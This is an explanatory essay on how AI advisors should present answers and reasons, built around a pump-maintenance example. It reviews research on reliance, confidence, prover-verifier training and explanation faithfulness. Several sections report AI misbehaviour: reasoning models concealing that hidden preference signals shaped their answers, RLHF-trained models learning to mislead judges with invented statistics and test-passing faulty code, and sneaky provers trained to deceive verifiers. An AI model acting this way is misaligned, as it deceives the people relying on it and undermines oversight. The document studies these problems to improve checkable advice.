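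Jurors who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that explanations would make bias easier to find and correct. These reasons closely resemble Vredenburgh's. An unsuccessful job applicant can use an explanation to prepare for the next application, whereas a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly.

A survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), seems to point the other way, but it doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. When adults in Britain were asked how important it is to explain an AI's decisions if doing so makes them less accurate, the most common answer, chosen by 31%, was that humans should make the decisions and be able to explain them. People who chose that answer may have been rejecting decisions by computers altogether.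 The juries' answers are a better guide because the jurors had several days to discuss specific cases.

All these people knew, or could assume, how accurate each imaginary system was. A real hospital has to establish how accurate its system is before it can ask patients to accept accuracy in place of reasons. A majority's preference for accuracy also doesn't remove one applicant's right to an explanation, just as most people's satisfaction with a court's verdicts doesn't remove a defendant's right to appeal.

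### Sorting decisions

An advisor should first find out whether anyone has a right to reasons, because a better record can't make up for withholding them. If no one does, and the person doesn't want to understand the answer for its own sake, the advisor can ask whether an outside check can confirm the answer. If there is no such check, the advisor should look for a record with enough similar cases, quick feedback and stable circumstances. Opaque advice with a good record is reliable, but it helps only if the person follows it, so even in the fourth row of this table, the plant needs to know how often the engineer follows the advice.

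| Decision | Is there a good record? | Can an outside check confirm the answer? | Does anyone need or have a right to reasons? | What the advisor should give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a hurricane will go | Yes | Not in time | No | The most accurate forecast, with its uncertainty |
| Whether a theorem is safe to use | Not needed | Yes, with a proof checker | No | The answer and a proof that a program can check |
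| Why a theorem is true | Not relevant | No, the checker confirms only that it is true | Yes, understanding is the goal | An explanation of the ideas |
| Whether to replace a familiar type of pump | Yes, if mechanics have opened enough old pumps | No | No | The most accurate answer, with the chance of failure |
| Whether to replace a new type of pump | No | No | Yes, the engineer has little else to go on | Readings and tests that she can repeat |
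| Which treatment a patient should have | Sometimes | No | Yes, the patient has to weigh the options | The likely results and risks of each treatment |
| Whether to refuse someone a loan | Sometimes | No | Yes, the applicant | The factors that actually led to the refusal |

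## Writing the advice

After choosing the kind of advice a decision calls for, the advisor still has to choose what to show the engineer first, how to state its confidence, which reasons to give and whether to mention another option. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but usually on members of the public doing short tasks, so the plant should treat the results as a starting point for its own tests.

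### What the person sees first

The advisor can open with its answer, or it can get the engineer to think before she sees it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways of making people think first. One had people decide, then see the AI's suggestion and change their answer if they wished. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI found it in 75% of the pictures. The three designs did about equally well, so the table combines them:

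| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People who had to think first caught more of the AI's mistakes, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, they were right on about 67% of the pictures where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once, so they probably also rejected more good advice. They found the system more complex, and people who liked it less and trusted it less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. An engineer may therefore ask the plant to remove the requirement to think first, even though it helps her catch mistakes.

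Deciding first has another drawback if the advisor is usually right, because people tend to keep their own answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. When the AI contradicted someone's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

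If the engineer has time, the advisor could instead begin by asking what she knows about the pump that isn't in the records. This would bring out facts that justify overruling the advisor, without making her commit to "replace" or "keep". None of these experiments tested this opening, so the plant would have to test it itself. If she is in a hurry, the advisor should give its answer first.

### Keeping the judgments separate

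Berger and colleagues propose not showing the person the AI's answer at all. The person and the AI decide separately, and if they agree, that decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. Let p be the AI's accuracy and a the accuracy of each person. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of right decisions is

a × p + a × (1 − p) × a + (1 − a) × p × a

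If two engineers are each right 70% of the time and the accurate advisor is right 92% of the time, the tiebreak gives the right answer 87.6% of the time. An engineer who follows opaque advice 60% of the time is right 83.2% of the time, and she would have to follow it more than 80% of the time to do better than the tiebreak.

In the reanalysis, this method beat ordinary AI advice on all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In Berger and colleagues' 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with explanations, the separate judgments did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

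The researchers calculated these results by combining answers people had already given, and no real team in these data followed the procedure. The formula is also optimistic, because people and AIs often find the same cases hard. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 53% of the time. The plant would need a second engineer for about a third of its pumps, so the procedure makes sense only for expensive decisions that can wait.

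### How to state confidence

People are poor at judging from an explanation whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a language model's answers were correct. The models' internal probabilities, which people couldn't see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, meaning that a right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one about three times in four. When people read the models' usual explanations, their estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60.

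The researchers then had the models open their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". In only those cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers were no more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. But the engineer can inspect a pump the advisor is unsure about, so the advisor should say what to inspect.

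For the pump, a number is also better than a phrase. Breakdowns are so costly that she should replace the pump when its chance of failure is above about 9%, and "I am somewhat sure it will last" could describe a chance above or below that.

General warnings are less useful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law-school admission test and count the beans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice. Each person got the advice in one of four forms: plain, with a reminder to verify it, with colours marking the model's most uncertain words, or as an argument that didn't state the answer.

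On the logic questions, all three changes made people follow wrong advice less often. The colours and the unstated answer also seemed to make them follow right advice less often. Bo and colleagues therefore compared the conditions by a ratio, counting only cases where the person had first disagreed with the advice:

share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed

Only the reminder clearly raised this ratio, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues suspect that people stop noticing a reminder that appears every time.

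A higher ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose a warning reduces the engineer's acceptance of the checkable advisor's right answers from 93% to 80%, and of its wrong answers from 75% to 60%. The ratio, calculated over all her decisions, rises from 1.24 to 1.33, but team accuracy falls from 86.6% to 84.8%.

A warning about a specific weakness is more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find its errors in three tasks. They also cite a study in which people were more satisfied with a language model's search tool than with ordinary search, even when it led them to worse decisions. The plant should therefore judge a warning by the engineer's decisions, not by whether she likes it.

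### How many reasons to give

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and with a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when it came with more text. But their AUC, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

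Giving people more evidence may not help either, even if it is relevant. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited scientific text written by a language model, using either ordinary citations or an interface that matched each claim to its evidence and showed which claims had none. With the detailed interface, they trusted the model less but changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. They found checking tiring and had limited time.

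The advisor should therefore give the engineer two or three readings that she can repeat quickly and leave out anything that merely sounds relevant. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

### Reasons the advisor did not use

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, whether or not that reason influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason step by step mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. The reasons these models give are still more faithful than those from models without this training.

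The problem remains in newer models. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 openly available models on questions of opinion, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. They gave the models hints about what the user would prefer to hear. When an answer matched that preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user.

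All 15 models stated this less often when the signs came from a file or email that a tool had fetched than when they were in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

Suppose the pump advisor searches the plant's email and finds a message in which the manager hopes to avoid another shutdown this quarter. It might recommend "keep" and cite the normal bearing temperature. The engineer could confirm the temperature and never learn that the email had influenced the recommendation. This may happen less often with pumps than in the experiment, because Gema and colleagues used only questions on which the model had no firm answer without the signs.

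People can learn something about a model's behaviour from its explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations helped people make such predictions and also made them more confident. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers had changed the question.

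Developers may be able to improve these accounts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to say, for example, whether an answer would change if part of the input were missing. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it. But to check whether a single reading affects the answer, a developer can remove it and run the advisor again.

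The advisor should separate statements about the pump, such as "The oil contains metal", from statements about its own reasoning, such as "I recommend replacement because the oil contains metal". If the advisor looked for supporting evidence after reaching its answer, it should say so. Supporting evidence is not a substitute for the advisor's actual reasons where the law entitles someone to them.

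### Whether to show another option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes that an AI should usually offer evidence instead of a verdict. The person chooses a possible answer, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. For a mark on a patient's skin, the system might narrow seven diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system would list the mark's colour and occasional bleeding in favour, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness against.

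Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal using a measure called the weight of evidence. For the pump, the weight that a reading gives to the idea that the pump is worn would be

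log (chance of the reading if the pump is worn / chance of the reading if it is sound)

If 60% of worn pumps have metal in their oil and 10% of sound ones do, finding metal has a weight of log 6. This weight is positive, so the finding supports replacing the pump. A negative weight would count against replacement.

In the experiment, 302 people judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, with help from a model that was wrong about half of the houses:

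| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the verdict hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about all three prices, no verdict | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence about all three prices took no longer than the others and did best on a score that combined accuracy and confidence. But when a model is wrong half the time, any design that makes people follow it less has an advantage. With only two options, the rates in the table imply that evidence without a verdict would be better only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time, and both pump advisors are more accurate than that. Evidence can also mislead. For one house, it pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone in that condition who explained their choice picked medium, but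 the price was high.

A later experiment found no clear difference in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme connected some of the words in a puzzle, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw its recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, however much they knew about such puzzles. Those who saw only evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9. If recommendations had the same effect on pump decisions, the engineer would make more needless replacements and miss fewer failures. That might be better for the plant, since a breakdown costs much more than a needless replacement.

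A reliable pump advisor should therefore keep its verdict and add the best evidence against it. Which verdict to give depends on what the plant knows about each method:

- **The accurate answer with its record**, if the record covers similar pumps and the engineer will follow the answer. The advisor should add any supporting evidence she can check.
- **The checkable answer**, if the record doesn't cover this type of pump, so nobody knows whether the opaque answer is more reliable. It is also the better choice if the plant can have only one kind of advisor and she seldom follows unexplained answers.
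- **Both answers**, if they conflict and the record covers similar pumps. The accurate one should come first, with the difference in reliability beside it.

In the third case, the advisor might write: "The model's recommendation is to replace the pump, but the readings you can take yourself point to keeping it. The two methods gave different answers for 10 similar pumps, and the model was right about 8 of them." Giving the count is more honest than writing "80%", because with only 10 cases the model's true success rate in such conflicts could plausibly be from 49% to 94%.

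### Three answers about the same pump

Suppose the accurate model gives the pump a 90% chance of failing before the planned shutdown in March. The developer removed one input at a time and found that the model relied mainly on the motor's current and slightly on the loss of pressure. It didn't use the vibration reading or the oil test, but both support its answer. The bearing temperature is normal.

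A new technician with ten minutes to decide needs an action and one quick check:

> Replace the pump on Friday. It has about a 90% chance of failing before March, and the model's predictions were correct for 920 of 1,000 similar pumps. Vibration is 3, below the alarm limit of 5 but high for this pump, which seldom goes above 1.64. Measure the vibration again now. If it is below 2, call the senior engineer before you order anything.

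The sentence about the limit is there because a technician who knew only the limit would probably conclude that the advisor was wrong.

An experienced engineer may know something that the advisor doesn't:

> My records stop on 1 May. Has anyone worked on this pump or its instruments since then? If not, I recommend replacing the pump. The model estimates a 90% chance of failure before March, mainly because of a pattern in the motor's current that you can't easily check. It also used the pressure reading, which I suggest ignoring if the flowmeter is unreliable. Without that reading, the estimate is still 85%. The model did not use the vibration (3 mm/s) or the metal in the oil, so they are separate evidence for replacement. The best evidence for keeping the pump is the normal bearing temperature.

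She can now say that a contractor replaced the flowmeter last week, and she already knows how little that changes the answer.

The manager has to defend two days of lost production:

> I recommend replacing the pump on Friday. A needless replacement would cost €40,000 and a breakdown €400,000. The pump has a 90% chance of failing before March, so keeping it means an expected loss of €360,000. Replacing it means a 10% chance of wasting €40,000, or €4,000 on average. The engineer measured vibration at almost twice this pump's usual maximum, and a laboratory found metal in the oil. The bearing temperature is normal. The model based its prediction mainly on the motor's current, and its predictions have been correct for 920 of 1,000 similar pumps. The vibration and oil results support the prediction but did not produce it.

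The manager can repeat every sentence of this to the owners without making a false claim about the system.

### A bad answer that passes the obvious check

> I am confident that this pump should be replaced because there is metal in the oil, a widely recognised sign of bearing wear. The raised vibration also supports this. AI can make mistakes, so important information is worth verifying.

If the engineer sends the oil to a laboratory, the test will confirm that it contains metal, and the answer will look better. But the answer's second sentence is false, because the model never used the oil test. The developer can discover this by running the model again without the oil result, because the chance of failure stays at 90%.

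The engineer may discover the problem only when another pump has clean oil but the same pattern in its motor current. Based on the explanation, she expects the advisor to say "keep", but it says "replace" and gives a different reason. By then, the manager may have told the owners that the system detects worn bearings from metal in the oil.

The answer also gives no probability, so she can't weigh the cost of a breakdown. The warning at the end doesn't specify what she should verify. An honest version of the second sentence would be "The oil contains metal, which supports replacing the pump, but the model did not use the oil test."

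## Training models to give answers that can be checked

If training rewarded answers only for being convincing, an answer that cited metal in the oil as its reason would do well even if the model had never used the oil test. A developer who wants checkable answers therefore has to reward convincing arguments for right answers and make convincing arguments for wrong answers hard to find. Researchers have tried to do this by training two models against each other.

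### A game between two models

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts with yes-or-no questions. It borrows an idea from computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* sends messages to a weaker, trusted *verifier*. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one for getting the verifier to answer "yes", even when that is wrong. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and tries to mislead it when the correct answer is "no".

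A good verifier has two properties:

- **Completeness.** Some prover can always convince it when the right answer is "yes".
- **Soundness.** No prover can convince it when the right answer is "no".

A verifier that always says "yes" when asked whether a pump needs replacing is complete but not sound, while one that always says "no" is sound but not complete.

In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a grid of 100 coloured squares contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the grid. The prover, which told it where to look, learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier learned to check the patch for itself.

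Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept improving the prover's attempts to deceive it. At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still right. When they did the same with another verifier, trained with a prover that always helped, none of its "yes" answers were right, because its training had never required it to check anything.

Anil and colleagues also proved that the game works as intended if the verifier commits to a rule before the prover chooses a strategy and before seeing the problem. A verifier that saw the problem first could choose the right answer without learning to check a proof. If the prover had to commit first, its best strategy would be to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier would use any information to answer "no" correctly.

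### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to mathematics problems with many possible answers. Their prover writes a full solution, and the verifier gives it a score for how likely it is to be correct. They therefore changed the two definitions:

- **Completeness.** The prover's solution to every problem is correct, and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

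Real models can't meet either standard perfectly, so the researchers looked for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that accepted most of its right solutions and few wrong ones.

One large model plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Let v be the verifier's score, and let q be 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's reward r(v, q) must meet two conditions:

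r(v, 1) > r(w, 0) for any scores v and w

r(v, 1) > r(w, 1) whenever v > w

Under the first condition, a solution that suits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, however convincing the latter is. Under the second, a more convincing solution gets a higher reward than a less convincing one if both suit the role.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first and the provers then make their best reply, the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. In equilibrium, the verifier can't give an incorrect solution a score above zero, because the sneaky prover could gain by writing that solution, and the verifier would then lose reward that a better rule would have earned. The helpful prover can't give a wrong answer either, because it could gain by giving a right one.

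The theorem assumes that the provers can write any solution and always find the best one, but real training guarantees neither. The theorem also doesn't require readable reasons, because a verifier that could solve every problem alone would satisfy both conditions even if the prover wrote only "45". The verifier must therefore be too weak to solve the problems reliably but strong enough to check a good solution.

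### A round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems with known answers. They kept half of the problems for training the verifier and half for training the prover. In the main experiment, developers had used about a thousand times less computing power to pretrain the verifier than the prover. Each round went as follows:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each of the verifier's problems. A program marks a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one.
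2. The verifier learns from an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions to give the correct ones higher scores.
3. The prover receives a role at random for each problem in its own half and writes several solutions. The verifier scores them, and the prover learns from the resulting rewards.
4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training mix, reset both models to their original weights and start again.

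In each round, the verifier is trained on the tricks that fooled it in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

The reward that worked best compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions, and their scores, after subtracting the average, are 2, 1, −1 and −2:

| Score | Final answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
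| 2 | Correct | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | Incorrect | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

Every solution with a below-average score gets −1, even if it suits the role. This breaks the theorem's first condition, but a reward that followed the condition more closely worked worse. With that reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions developed such different styles that a tiny model could tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

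The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. With a verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not get better at resisting deception. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

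### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model with a reward only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible.

For OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors judged solutions as correct or incorrect, with 45 seconds for each, and made 15,983 judgments in total. The paper reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from correctness-only training as on those from less optimised models, and that training with the prover-verifier game achieved half the accuracy gain of correctness-only training. Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) puts accuracy at 80% after correctness-only training and 60% after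 the game. Together with the half gain, these figures imply that the starting model was right roughly 40% of the time.

| Training | Model's accuracy | Judges with 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, lightly trained on human-written mathematics | About 40% | Reliably told correct solutions from incorrect ones |
| Reward for correct answers only | About 80% | Made nearly twice as many errors |
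| Prover-verifier game | About 60% | Did about as well as with the starting model |

The *legibility tax*, the accuracy given up for checkable answers, was about 20 percentage points here. In the pump calculation, a loss that large would outweigh the benefit of checkable advice, even if the engineer followed opaque advice only 60% of the time.

The table also shows that judges' accuracy and speed improved from one round of the game to the next, but by the end had only returned to the level of the starting model. The game made the model more accurate while keeping its solutions legible, but it did not make them more legible than they were before training, though the paper's title may suggest otherwise.

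These models are old, so the cause of the gap matters more than the exact figures. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the tax, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, whereas a person can solve a hard problem on scrap paper and then write a clean copy. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution.

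### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tried this by first training a *solver* only to get answers right, then leaving it unchanged. A *translator* reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a solution that is easy to check. In its honest role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the true answer and must argue for a different one. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as before.

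Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept every correct translated solution, but the solver doesn't have to be right about every problem. They prove that this game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound.

They tested the method on 1,024 grade-school problems, using small models released in 2023 and 2024:

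| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The ordinary game lost 34.7 percentage points compared with the solver, and the translator lost 0.1. On these figures, separating solving from translating removes almost all of the loss.

But the translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, so it can preserve the solver's accuracy by copying one number, even if its explanation is useless. The ordinary game may also have been a weak baseline. Its prover could not reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of the tax, and they stopped that game at the fourth round but ran the translator's for eight.

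Kim and Lee did not test their method's output on people, so the experiment does not show whether the translations are easier to check. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds.

### What can go wrong in translation

One of Kim and Lee's examples shows how a shorter solution can be worse. The problem is to find how many books a library lent over two days if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, then adds 42 to get 168. The untrained translator's version is wordy but includes both steps. After eight rounds of training, the honest translation works out that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

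The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps and gives 126 as the answer. A reader who checked only whether the answer matched the last calculation would reject the right solution and accept the wrong one.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. This requires much less than reporting how the solver reached the answer. The translator could replace the solver's method with a tidier one without changing the reward. A sound new argument is just as good for an engineer who wants to check an answer, but a bank that must tell an applicant why it refused a loan needs the reasoning the solver actually used.

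Another problem arises when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. An honest translator must keep the wrong answer, and in the theoretical game it gets a higher reward for making that answer more convincing. In practice, Kim and Lee used a reward that is highest for mildly convincing translations of wrong answers, lower for very convincing ones, and lowest for unconvincing ones. The reader's only protection is therefore to spot the flaw, which polishing may hide. When Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite finished justifications for school mathematics in clearer styles, error verifiability fell.

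The accurate pump advisor leaves no written working to translate, so a translator would have to look for separate evidence.

### Evidence from other tasks

Recent studies have tested whether training models to give checkable answers reduces their accuracy on tasks beyond grade-school mathematics, though mostly without human readers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, from geometry to rearranging tables of numbers. To measure whether the model's reasoning was *sufficient*, they removed the final answer and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the second model gave the same answer both times.

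When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On many of these tasks, the model apparently didn't need written reasoning. For example, it could improve at rearranging tables while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both insufficient and unimportant to the answer, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well.

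The researchers then changed the reward to

reward = score for the answer + α × sufficiency

With α set to 1, the reasoning became more sufficient and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question before measuring sufficiency.

In another experiment, on eight tasks where reasoning had become almost useless, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on explanations written by a stronger model. With 512 examples, sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.75. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of them. Teaching a model to show its steps can therefore make it more accurate, although here the model may also have learned better methods from the explanations.

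These results are encouraging, but sufficiency is a lenient measure. Reasoning can pass with steps missing, and it can pass if the second model gives the same wrong answer twice. The second model was also strong, so the study doesn't show whether a weaker reader could follow the reasoning or find a mistake in it.

Roytburg and colleagues did use weak readers, on competition mathematics. Small models had to identify the incorrect solutions in a set of real model solutions. They were scored on a measure that combines the share of wrong solutions a reader catches with the share of its flags that are correct, where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.47 on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model in the study, compared with 0.80 on those from Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.85 on those from DeepSeek-R1, both about 11 percentage points less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. But these models differ in many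 ways besides legibility, so the gap in accuracy doesn't measure the tax. To measure it, a developer has to train the same model with and without a reward for legibility and then test both versions on the same readers.

*Sufficiency* rewards a whole chain of reasoning at once. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that checks individual claims. The developer first teaches the model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program can extract each claim and compare it with the truth. The developer then rewards correct answers and correct claims separately, and the balance between the two rewards changes as the model improves. For a pump, the program could check the claim that vibration is 3 millimetres per second against the sensor's records. It would not detect if the model left out the most important reading.

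### When nobody knows the answer

Every version of the game above needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are wrong. But people most need checkable reasons for questions that nobody has answered yet. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers will also write legible solutions in subjects without them. They trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

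*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out that models rewarded for correct final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept invalid proofs with obvious flaws. People can find a gap in a proof without having seen a correct one, so the project trains a verifier to do the same and uses its judgments to help train the prover. As the proofs become harder to check, the developers use more computing power to check them and train a better verifier on the results. This reduces the need for known solutions, but if the verifier always overlooks a certain kind of gap, the next verifier will learn from its labels to overlook it too.

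Pump decisions are harder to verify because two pumps with identical readings can have different outcomes. The same argument for replacement, based on those readings, is then right for one pump and wrong for the other. A verifier given only the readings can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't be both complete and sound. A developer could still train a model to justify a stated chance of failure, but would need the outcomes of many similar pumps to tell whether 90% was a better answer than 70%.

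### Whether small models can stand in for people

A prover trained to satisfy a small verifier could learn habits that help the verifier but confuse people, because the two may miss different mistakes. The best evidence against this concern is that legibility to the verifier did carry over to the human judges, who became faster and more accurate over the rounds even though nobody trained the prover on their judgments. Each judge saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and the incorrect ones included the helpful prover's own mistakes, which are the kind an engineer has to catch.

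The reply is good evidence for the judges' kind of task, checking arithmetic that most adults can do themselves. Half of the solutions they saw were wrong, so they had more reason to be suspicious than someone who uses a reliable advisor. The researchers also left out problems for which a model's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round. This evidence doesn't show that an engineer would catch more mistakes in advice about a pump if she couldn't have judged the advice alone.

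The evidence that deception also carries over is weaker. In an earlier pilot study, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on. The pilot had only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. If the effect is real, the game also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which developers have to keep away from users. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions.

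The game might work better if the verifier could ask questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* argues that the original design has important theoretical limitations, and Kirchner and colleagues expect that several rounds of conversation would let the models learn from far fewer examples. An engineer would also benefit, since she could ask why the advisor had ignored the bearing temperature. But a small model might ask different questions from hers, so the developer would still have to test whether the answers improve her decisions. The developer could also use those decisions in training.

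## Training explanations on the decisions people make with them

To train an advisor on the engineer's decisions, a developer needs a reward that goes up when the engineer decides correctly. Asking whether she liked the explanation is much easier, because she can answer at once, while it may take months to find out whether the pump fails. Developers of language models often train on such ratings, but a high rating doesn't mean the explanation led to a good decision.

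### Why approval is the wrong reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when its training rewards approval. The reward usually comes from a reward model trained to imitate people's ratings.

In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. In a pilot study, people mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

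| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and to avoid contradicting itself. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

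Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in the story task. The software cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the language model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model received none of the story. When they switched to a newer language model that reasoned step by step and gave both models the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. But they repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, though the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

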